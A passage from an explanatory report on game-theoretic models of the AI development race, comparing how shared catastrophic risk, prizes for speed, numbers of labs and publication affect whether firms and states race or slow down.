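Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. When capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth during which the danger continues. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress.

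### States that fear catastrophe more than defeat

At full enmity, the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model regard a disaster as no worse than a rival's victory. A government might well regard it as worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, whichever of them caused it, and *C* can be much larger than 1.

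Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state can also win, more slowly but without that risk, so a pause in this model is closer to careful development than to a halt. The parameter σ (sigma) represents technological uncertainty and sets how much the outcome depends on luck.

If two states are equally capable, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, this gain is worth the risk as long as *C* is below about 1.6. Both states then race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption.

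If *C* is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever its rival does, and they are in Safe Harmony. If *C* is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they are in Trust, where each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

The world of Trust is large because pausing alone achieves very little. If one of two racing states pauses, the other will probably win anyway, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. But the pausing state's chance of a safe victory drops from about 43% to 18%. A catastrophe has to be extremely bad for a reduction of three percentage points in risk to justify that loss.

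Roussel and colleagues call their fourth world Subversion. The leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 boost a state gets from racing. With the other settings as before, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Above that, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. A clear lead can therefore remove the need for trust, because the laggard knows the leader will pause.

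The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states enter Trust at about 0.8 instead of 1.6, and Safe Harmony at about 5.9 instead of 8.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 with *W* = 1 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances less. The 15% risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. At a 5% risk, with the settings otherwise unchanged from the original, Trust would begin at about 2.9.

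Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes suggest that people see loss of control as increasingly costly. But *C* measures that cost relative to the value of winning. News that makes AI look more dangerous often makes it look more powerful too, and if the perceived value of winning grows as fast as the perceived cost, *C* does not change. Roussel and colleagues do say that their conclusion assumes the other variables stay fixed.

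### Laggards, and leaders who want to get it over with

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine a longer contest between two states. Both learn about a technology over time, and at each stage they can wait or deploy some version of it. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the contest reduces the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than 1. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without any risk.

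If two equally knowledgeable states both wait for that point, each has an even chance of losing, for an average harm of *e*/2. A state can try to win sooner with a modest version of the technology. Under the conditions of one of the paper's main results, both states wait in the safest equilibrium if *e* times the chance that such an attempt ends the contest is no more than twice its chance of causing a disaster. For example, if an attempt has a 50% chance of ending the contest, including a 5% chance of a disaster, they wait only if *e* is at most 0.2, which means a disaster must be at least five times as bad as losing.

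A state that has fallen behind may be less patient. If it strongly fears losing and its cruder technology has a reasonable chance of working, it deploys at once and accepts the higher risk. It becomes more cautious if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. A trailing state waits if it has little chance of winning or little fear of losing. Stafford and colleagues conclude that a close race can be either safer or more dangerous than an unequal one.

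Stafford and colleagues also find that a shared loss can encourage risk-taking. A state that wins quickly prevents its rival from causing a disaster later, so the leading state may deploy a risky technology just to end the race if it fears the laggard will be reckless. This motive disappears when they assume that a disaster harms only the state that caused it, although states still take risks to win.

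If states hold back because of the danger, reducing it can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with *e* = 0.3, both states hold back from their most powerful technology when each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further improvements do help, because states that already use the technology at every stage can't respond by using it more.

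### When racing is stable too

The main objection to relying on a shared loss is that racing is also an equilibrium over a wide range of risks. Fear of a common disaster makes mutual restraint possible, but a developer that expects its rivals to race may still do best by racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can get stuck in a race at an effective hazard of 0.9. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states can get stuck in one when a catastrophe is eight times as bad as a safe victory is good. In the RAND model, no shared loss is large enough to rule out a racing equilibrium.

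Katzke and Futerman show how a government that takes the danger seriously could still build a superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the consequences equally bad whether China dominates the world or loses control. The United States therefore builds, at a 10% risk to everyone's survival, including its own. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the technology remained just as dangerous.

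Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once a market passes a critical size, companies also race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. But according to the University of Chicago's account of their work, a company that could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously would lead its competitors to slow down too, which could leave them all better off.

The prospect of a race can also help hold an agreement together. In a repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries threaten to accelerate forever if either does so once. The threat is credible because accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, the threat is enough to keep both countries at baseline, provided that, until AGI arrives, they do better if both stay there than if both accelerate. The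 threat weakens as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in the next round, because a country that breaks the agreement then has less time to suffer from its rival's retaliation.

There are also conditions under which perpetual racing is not an equilibrium. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each advance at full speed until they choose to stop, and cannot start again. Each sees immediately when the other stops. Beyond a certain level of capability, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. A firm can solve this coordination problem by stopping first. Its rival sees that it has stopped for good, no longer fears falling behind, and prefers to stop too. Both firms can work this out in advance, so neither goes beyond that level.

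Real companies can restart a project, and their rivals may not know that they have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that perpetual racing can become an equilibrium again if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. Even with perfect information, the firms may stop very late. In one of their examples, two firms divide a growing prize according to their relative capabilities. At one of the settings they plot, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a capability of about 1.9, after running a 44% risk of disaster. Two competing firms can continue to about 3.5, by which point the cumulative risk is 78%.

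## The view that a shared catastrophe restrains no one

In the models of the previous section, competitors may race despite fearing a common disaster, because each expects the others to race. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University and the American University of the Middle East, reaches a stronger result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised May 2026). In that paper, the cost of a disaster that ruins everyone has no effect on when competitors deploy their AI. If that is right, making people more afraid of a catastrophe will not slow a race.

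### How the cost of the disaster cancels out

Two players are trying to build AGI, whose economic value *V* changes unpredictably over time. The first to deploy, the leader, pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *p* the AI is safe, and the other player, the follower, gets a share *S* of its value while the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − *p* there is a disaster, which costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

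Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

To see when a player would rather lead than follow, subtract the second payoff from the first. The term (1 − *p*)*D* is in both, so it disappears, leaving

(1 − 2*S*)*pV* − *I*.

This is positive when *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Above it, a player deploys to stop its rival from deploying first. A player with no rival would wait until *V* reached the survival threshold, (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*p*), above which the leader's payoff is positive.

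Suppose *I* is 1, *p* is 0.8 and *S* is 0, so the winner takes everything, as Tan thinks it roughly would with AGI.

| Disaster cost *D* | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 26.25 |

Between the two thresholds, players deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If *V* is 2 and *D* is 10, the leader expects −1.4 and the follower −2. If *D* is 100, they expect −19.4 and −20. Leading is better by 0.6 in both cases, and the worse disaster only widens the range of values at which players deploy at a loss.

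With a private loss, the follower in this example would get 0 instead of −2 or −20, and a player would hold out for 3.75 or 26.25 before leading. The leader loses *D* in a disaster either way, but it deploys sooner under a shared loss because following is then just as dangerous as leading. Tan's proposed remedies therefore either charge the deploying player alone or share out the prize.

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) shows that the region exists if and only if *D* is larger than *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)). When the winner takes everything, any disaster cost above zero is enough. If the follower gets 20% of the value and the other numbers stay the same, *D* must be more than about 1.7.

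The disaster's cost cancels out of the preemption threshold, but its probability does not, because only a safe AI is worth winning. If *p*, the probability that the AI is safe, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 2.5, and at 0.1 it is 10. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not by itself slow the race. This follows if the accident only persuades people that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. If it also persuades developers that their own systems are likely to fail, they will wait for a more valuable AI, even in this model.

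A player that waited for the survival threshold would still deploy too early for the two players together, because together they lose 2*D* in a disaster. With *D* = 10, the survival threshold is 3.75 and their joint threshold is 6.25. Tan's calculation includes only the players' losses. If people outside the race also lost 80 in the same disaster, the total loss would be 100, and deployment would be worth the risk for everyone combined only above 26.25. The preemption threshold would still be 1.25.

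### Believing oneself the safer developer

So far both players have had the same chance of building a safe AI. Tan next supposes that a player puts its own chance at *p*<sub>self</sub> and its rival's at a lower *p*<sub>rival</sub>. When the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading becomes

*p*<sub>self</sub>*V* − *I* + *D*(*p*<sub>self</sub> − *p*<sub>rival</sub>).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is what the player believes it gains by keeping a more dangerous AI out of the world. With *D* = 10 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the premium is 1. That cancels the investment cost, so the player deploys at any positive value of *V*. With *D* = 100, the premium is 10, and the player would deploy even a worthless AI to be first.

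The people most worried about catastrophe may therefore be in the greatest hurry, if they also think they are the safest developers. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Each has justified joining the race partly by what less careful or less democratic rivals would do. Two competitors can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

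By the same formula, a shared loss restrains a player that thinks its rival is safer, a case Tan does not pursue. If the player puts its own chance at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8, its threshold with *D* = 10 is about 2.9, twice what it would be if it thought its rival no safer than itself. With *D* = 100 it is about 15.7. If the developers agreed on which of them was safer, a large shared loss would thus encourage that one to go first and the other to stand aside. Overconfidence causes the trouble, which gets worse as *D* rises.

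### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Tan thinks the fear of mutual destruction won't restrain an AI race as it restrained the Cold War powers, though many people expect it to. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack survives, so Tan gives waiting a payoff of 0. If *p* is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, a state attacks only when the prize is above (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. This is the survival threshold with *S* = 0. It rises with *D*, and it rises steeply when the enemy can reliably retaliate. With *D* = 10, it is 3.75 if a first strike has an 80% chance of success and 100 if the chance is 10%.

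In the AI race, a player that waits isn't safe, because its rival's AI may destroy it anyway. It also can't threaten to retaliate against a rival whose AI works. In *Nuclear fallacy*, an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan adds that states will race despite a high probability of catastrophe because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. This argument differs from the cancellation, because in the equations with *S* = 0, a player beaten by a safe AI gets 0, which is far better than a disaster. Counting defeat as a loss would lower the preemption threshold, but the cancellation doesn't depend on it.

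The contrast depends largely on Tan's assumption that a nuclear state that waits faces an enemy that also waits, whereas an AI developer that waits faces a rival that deploys. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the two situations the same structure. In the post, a nuclear state's payoff is 0 if neither side strikes, −2 if it strikes alone and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike, and −5 if only the enemy strikes. The state does best to refrain if the enemy refrains and to strike if the enemy strikes, because striking weakens the blow it receives. Nuclear deterrence therefore also depends on each side expecting the other to hold back.

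Retaliation does make that expectation easier to sustain. A state that attacks a well-protected arsenal is almost certain to suffer for it, while an AI developer with *p* = 0.8 has an 80% chance of winning outright. The developer suffers only if its own AI fails, and nobody can make that failure more likely in order to deter the developer.

### If the rival might wait too

Tan compares leading with following but gives no payoff for the case where neither player deploys. In that case, neither pays the investment cost or suffers a disaster, so the natural payoff for each is 0. With *V* = 2 and *D* = 10, a player that deploys has an expected payoff of −1.4. Neither player therefore has a reason to deploy if these values stay the same and each is confident that the other will never deploy.

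Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, illustrates this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn the house down, so a second one adds no danger. Either neighbour would forgo candles if they lived there alone. But if one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to light candles, and also for neither to light any.

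In Conitzer's version for AI, two players each decide whether to let an AI begin designing its own successors. A player that does so gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of, say, 1.5 to each player. If a second such project adds no danger, the players are in the same position as the neighbours. If it adds as much danger as the first, going ahead always adds 1.5 to a player's own expected damage for a benefit of 1, so neither goes ahead, whatever it expects the other to do. The harm from the rival's project cancels out of a player's decision in both cases, but the harm from the player's own project cancels out only when the rival's would have done all the damage anyway. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two cases.

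However, two players may be unable to keep waiting. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2015) analyses races between two firms to make an irreversible investment. An advantage to moving first may trigger preemption, for instance when no later equilibrium would give the firms as much as moving now. Tan's payoffs can produce this situation.

Suppose that *V* stays at 2, *D* is 10, and *p* rises gradually over time as safety research continues, as Tan assumes. The players could both wait until *p* reaches 0.99, when leading is worth 0.88 and following −0.1, an average of 0.39. But each would then do better to deploy a day before the other, and if both plan to do that, each would do better to deploy a day earlier still. This stops only at *p* = 0.5, where leading is no longer better than following and each player expects −5. With *D* = 100, they would still deploy at *p* = 0.5, and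 each would expect −50.

This argument supports Tan's conclusion much better than the bare comparison of two payoffs, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the players expect someone to deploy eventually. If *D* is so large that *V* can never reach the survival threshold, there is no final date to reason back from, and waiting remains an equilibrium. The second is that each player can deploy first by moving only slightly earlier than the other, so that *p* hardly changes from one step to the next. A developer that has to deploy months earlier to be sure of going first may give up a good deal of safety.

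*D* no longer cancels if holding back lowers the probability of a disaster by some amount *q*, perhaps because the rival would deploy later and more safely, or might not deploy at all. With *V* = 2 and the other numbers as before, the advantage of leading is 0.6 − *qD*. Holding back is then better if it reduces the risk by more than 6 percentage points when *D* is 10, or by more than 0.6 points when *D* is 100. So a worse disaster does restrain the players, and quite strongly, unless holding back doesn't reduce the risk at all. Tan notes that the cancellation also works with more than two players. Extra rivals probably make *q* smaller, since any one of them could deploy in place of a developer that waits.

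### A race already under way

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a large enough shared cost makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Tan replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's game the race is already under way and the opponent's acceleration is the default.

The two models lead to the same choice when a rival is expected to accelerate. In the RAND model, no shared cost is large enough to stop a country that expects this, and Tan's cancellation is the same result in different notation. The models differ on whether developers should assume their rivals will accelerate, which algebra with the disaster term cannot settle.

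A race that has started is some evidence about what rivals will do, but it doesn't commit them to deploying a model that might destroy them. A company that has been improving its models for years still has to make that decision, and it may decide differently if its rivals hold back. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours may have reached their dangerous equilibrium out of habit. They had always lit tiny candles, and when the shops suddenly had only very large ones, each still expected the other to keep lighting candles. Conitzer thinks people in this position ought to be able to coordinate on stopping, because the large candles have changed the game.

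In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing even if the firms are already racing, because a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. Tan also allows for restraint during a race if developers can monitor each other. A developer that could verify its rival was far from being able to deploy could ignore the preemption threshold and wait until deployment was worth the risk. The potential harm from a disaster would then affect the leader's decision even though the race had started. Tan expects this restraint to end when one side gets close to being able to deploy, since a laggard that can see it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system.

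As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while researchers were warning of catastrophe. The model predicts this, but the two governments might also have sped up because they were stuck in the worse equilibrium of a coordination game or didn't believe the warnings.

### Safety that nobody chooses

The developers in this game choose when to deploy, and they can make deployment safer only by waiting. Tan assumes that safety improves over time at the same fixed rate for both, and acknowledges this as a limitation. Tan expects that if developers could choose how much to spend on safety, they would have different chances of success, which would produce the saviour premium.

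In Kapelko's model, the rate depends on spending on safety research. A voluntary matchmaker would fund this research by charging AI companies a fee for arranging to share computing power and data. If the follower gets some of the prize but less than half, enough research closes the suicide region, provided it doesn't also speed up AI capabilities. With *I* = 1 and a follower's share of 20%, the region closes when *p* reaches about 97% if *D* is 10, and about 99.7% if *D* is 100.

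A developer's own safety effort also depends on *D*, even if its rival is certain to race. In the example with *V* = 2, suppose that each player has an even chance of deploying first. One of them can raise its own *p* from 0.8 to 0.9, but the extra care would cut its chance of being first to 30%. If *D* is 1, the extra care lowers that player's expected payoff. If *D* is 10, it raises the payoff from −1.7 to −1.46, and if *D* is 100, from −19.7 to −16.76. The player benefits from the extra care whenever *D* is above 2, even though the loss is fully shared and its rival takes no extra care.

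## The view that each developer counts only its fraction of the risk, and that the prize matters more

A developer that can choose how much to slow down has some reason to do so even when everyone shares the loss, because its own work creates part of the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Gan compares this reason with the reasons to hurry. Gan models a race among AI companies (labs) that compete for a commercial prize and ignore the losses a catastrophe would cause their rivals. In the main example, the prize explains more of the labs' speed than the ignored losses do.

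### Three labs in a takeoff

The race takes place during a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A lab can therefore choose to be more careful only by going more slowly.

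When the labs spend half their compute on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months. A lab that spends only a quarter arrives about four months later. The delay is this short because extra research compute brings diminishing returns and because a slower lab does more of its work in later months, when it has more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months however fast the labs go.

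In this model, systems become more dangerous as they become more capable, and training a stronger one adds further danger. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers, and a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. A slower takeoff exposes the labs to dangerous systems for longer but leaves them better prepared. Without safety research, delay would only add risk, and neither the labs nor a regulator using the model would want to slow down.

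Gan measures risk by adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff. Cutting this total by 0.01, which Gan writes as 1%, raises the chance of survival by about 1% of its previous value. If all three labs took 19 months instead of 18, the extra exposure would add about 2.6% and the extra safety knowledge would remove about 10.8%. The net cut, 8.3% after rounding, would raise a 25% chance of survival to a little over 27%.

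A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. When the three labs move at equal speeds, each contributes a third of the hazard, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the hazard depends only on the leader. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize, to 55% for a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together.

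Gan takes much of the scenario from *How to pace the US frontier*, proposals for regulating American AI companies that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The scenario has three companies, an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed. Regulation based on outside risk assessments might reduce that chance to about 40%. The group gives these numbers "for the sake of example".

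### What a month of delay has to achieve

If all three labs are moving at the same pace and one arrives a month later, it gets its money later, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% at Gan's discount rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. Because the prize is worth 1.5 times what the lab can expect to have if there is no catastrophe, this lowers its expected payoff by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

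In return, the lab is less likely to lose everything. Let *V* be the cut in total hazard when all three labs take an extra month. A lab that delays alone achieves only a third of that cut, because the other two are as dangerous as before. It therefore delays only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, or *V* is at least about 8.3%.

A common rule that delayed all three labs by a month would not change their chances of winning the prize. Each would lose only 0.25% and benefit from the whole of *V*, so the labs would gain whenever *V* was above 0.25%.

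The lab that decides alone has reason to avoid a catastrophe, since it would lose its whole stake. But its research endangers three equal stakes, and it owns only one. With *N* labs and no harm to outsiders, it internalizes 1/*N* of the harm, just as the courier firm that closed the bridge to five firms internalized 20%.

In the general formulas, *r* is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, here one half. The contest sensitivity κ is how much a head start improves a lab's odds, here 7.5% a month.

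| How the labs decide | Cut in hazard needed for a month of delay | With three labs |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule | *r* | 0.25% |
| Separately, with no prize for speed | *Nr* | 0.75% |
| Separately, with a prize for speed | *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π | 8.3% |

### How much of the race the prize explains

In the main example, each further month of delay achieves less than the one before. The labs slow down until another month no longer achieves the cut they need. Gan compares the race with three alternatives:

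| | Cut needed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the second row, a lab still competes for the prize but counts the losses its research may cause its rivals as its own.

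The common rule nearly stops capability research. The labs still reach the end of the takeoff, but only because their compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, by which time 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire compute at the start. Gan treats this growth as given, but a lab that did almost no capability research for years might not keep buying chips at that rate. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best limit on capability research would be 7.7% of compute, which leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

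The prize's share of the difference in risk between the race and the common rule depends on whether the prize or the labs' neglect of each other's losses is removed first. If the prize for speed is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference. If the labs first start counting all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only 39% of the difference. Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65%.

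The order in which Gan removes the two causes matters because their effects multiply. The prize raises the loss from a month's delay by a factor of 11, from 0.25% to 2.75%. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit needs a cut three times as large, whatever the loss from delay. Together, the two causes make the required cut 33 times as large as under the common rule. By these factors, the prize is the stronger cause whichever comes first.

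The prize is no longer the stronger cause if the race is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, again making the prize just strong enough for racing labs to spend half their compute on research. The labs now need each month of delay to cut the hazard by 1.7%. The prize multiplies the cost of delay by only about 2.3, while counting a third of the hazard still multiplies the required cut by three. The risk falls to about 10% if speed wins no prize, and to about 8% if each lab counts all its hazard. The prize explains 69% of the difference from the common rule if Gan removes it first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average.

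The shift follows from how Gan measures the pull of the prize. The model has no direct evidence of how much a head start is worth, so Gan assumes that labs spend half their compute on research and attributes to the prize whatever discounting and the neglect of rivals cannot explain. In a less dangerous takeoff, a month of delay achieves less, so a smaller prize is enough to explain why labs don't accept it. The prize term also includes any other reason labs have for hurrying.

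One such reason could be that labs think a catastrophe is unlikely. In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the neglect of rivals' losses are enough to make labs spend more than half their compute on research, even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk from AI in general are 5% to 10%, and reasonably expects a full-speed takeoff to be more dangerous. But a lab acts on its own estimate. If it puts the full-speed risk at 10%, it may be racing mainly because it counts only a third of that risk.

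The comparison also depends on the discount rate. At 10% a year instead of 3%, a lab loses about 0.83% by waiting a month, even without a prize. With the main example's 75% risk and the same 50% research share, the prize multiplies that loss by only 3.3, barely more than the factor of three from the neglected losses. The claim that the prize matters more therefore holds for patient labs in a very dangerous race but is doubtful elsewhere.

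### If a lab counted more of the loss

Gan works out what happens when a lab counts a third of the hazard it adds and when it counts all of it. The same reasoning covers any other fraction, although Gan does not write it out. If a lab counts a fraction *f*, a month of delay is worth *f* × *V* to it and still costs 2.75%. The cut it needs is therefore

2.75/*f* percent a month.

At *f* = 1/2 this is 5.5%, and at *f* = 1/10 it is 27.5%.

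Gan's other calculations show what the labs would do at several of these levels. At *f* = 0.61 they need a cut of 4.5%, spend 8% of their compute on research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. At *f* = 0.4 they spend about 25% on research, and the chance is 66%. By *f* = 0.26 the chance is 81% and they spend 95% on research, which is everything except the 5% for safety, so counting an even smaller fraction can't make them any faster. In this example, a lab that counts a tenth of the loss is therefore no more reckless than one that counts a quarter, and making it count slightly more would not change what it does.

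These fractions are shares of the labs' combined loss, because Gan includes no losses to anyone else. If outsiders would lose ten times as much as all the labs together, the racing labs would behave as before, though each would bear only a thirty-third of the total. A lab that had to count everyone's losses would have an *f* of 11 and would need a cut of only 0.25%, the same as under the common rule, even though it could still win the prize. The common rule would then be too lax. If outsiders lost nothing from delay, slowing down would be worthwhile for a cut of about 0.02% a month.

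### When one lab holds back

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone removes its own part of the risk. If one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, as the common rule would require, the total risk falls from 75% to 57%. Most of this drop comes from the restrained lab itself, since the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals changed nothing. The rivals also cut their research, but only from 50% of compute to 35%.

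With one lab out of contention, a head start does more to decide which of the other two wins, so the rivals gain more from speed. But each also has a better chance of the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. Near the starting point in Gan's example, these effects exactly cancel, and the rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint. If the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other business, they would respond by speeding up a little.

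In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company's commitment to caution can benefit everyone (UChicago Harris, 2026). In Gan's model, rivals slow down too little for even drastic restraint to benefit the lab that starts it. By Gan's payoff formula, the restrained lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, because it almost certainly loses the prize, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Under the common rule, each of the three labs would get about 3.3 times its payoff in the race.

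Milder restraint has a similar result. The total risk falls to 68% if one lab limits its research to 10% of compute, and to 52% if all three do. In each case Gan tries, one lab acting alone achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together.

### When labs publish everything

Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its capability findings. They would then share a single frontier, and research by one lab would bring every lab's arrival forward equally, so working faster would no longer improve a lab's chance of winning the prize.

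Publication also removes the factor of three, although each lab still bears only a third of the labs' combined loss. If one lab increases its research, it now adds a third as much speed to the shared frontier, and a third as much hazard, as the same increase by all three labs would. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab compares the full hazard with the full discounting gain, as the common rule does, and needs a cut of only 0.25%.

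Publishing removes a lab's private reason to hurry only if the lab publishes everything immediately. Delaying publication gives the lab a head start, and withholding research gives it a private reason to hurry again. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read the published findings.

AI Futures Project uses a similar idea for a narrower purpose. It suggests requiring companies to devote a share of their compute, eventually perhaps 25%, to safety research whose code and results they publish by default. A company that secretly used this compute to improve capabilities would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The rule would discourage this, but the company could still keep the findings of its ordinary capability research private.

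### More safety research at the same time

Gan fixes safety research at 5% of compute because the model leaves out the revenue that real labs need from customers. Without that revenue, a lab free to choose would give the customers' share of compute to safety research. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers whether compute for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also slows the takeoff.

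The racing labs in the main paper respond to better safety by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25%, the labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. In another test, each month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge, which would lower the risk to 63% at the old pace. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk ends up at 66%. Any policy that improves safety work without limiting speed would lose some of its effect this way, including the audits that six AI and chip companies committed to in a White House accord in September 2026.

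### More labs

Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs in the race, 75% with three, and 81% with four. The value of the prize and of each lab's other business stays the same as labs are added, and each new lab brings its own compute.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms make the race riskier, although their model divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make a market with few firms safer, because the firms can spend more on both safety and capabilities. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

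An earlier model by one of the same economists gives the opposite result. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The risk depends only on the least restricted technology. It is always an equilibrium for all players to choose the loosest restrictions, since a player gains nothing by holding back alone, but there may also be safer equilibria, and Polborn examines the safest.

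In Polborn's numerical example, the prize for winning is a tenth the size of each player's loss in a catastrophe. If a 10% stronger technology multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.3, the formula gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe with two players and 4.5% with five. If the same advantage multiplies the odds by 17, the risk is 42% with two players and 32% with five. So even a small prize can lead players to take large risks when a slight edge decides who wins it. The risk is highest with two players because a slight edge is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field.

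A player's own loss hardly shrinks as others join. As Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." Each of Gan's labs also loses its whole stake in a catastrophe, however many rivals it has. The labs become more reckless as their number grows because Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among them. Each lab then contributes a smaller part, so it reduces the total hazard less by slowing down.

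Gan also tries the alternative, in which every new lab is as dangerous as the existing ones. The cut that a lab needs is then highest with three labs, at 8.3%, and falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Beyond three, each lab becomes a little more careful as others join, much as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs, because more projects can go wrong. In Polborn's model, an extra project with the same restrictions as the others adds no danger, because either all of them are safe or the catastrophe would have happened without it. The effect of another competitor on the danger of a race therefore depends a good deal on whether its AI could fail when the others' would not.

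## How safety effort changes with the share of the loss a developer bears

The models described so far differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much of their disagreement comes from who bears the loss. To isolate that effect, this section takes the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which is simple enough to extend, and changes only the loss. The extension is this report's own calculation and does not appear in this form in the papers.

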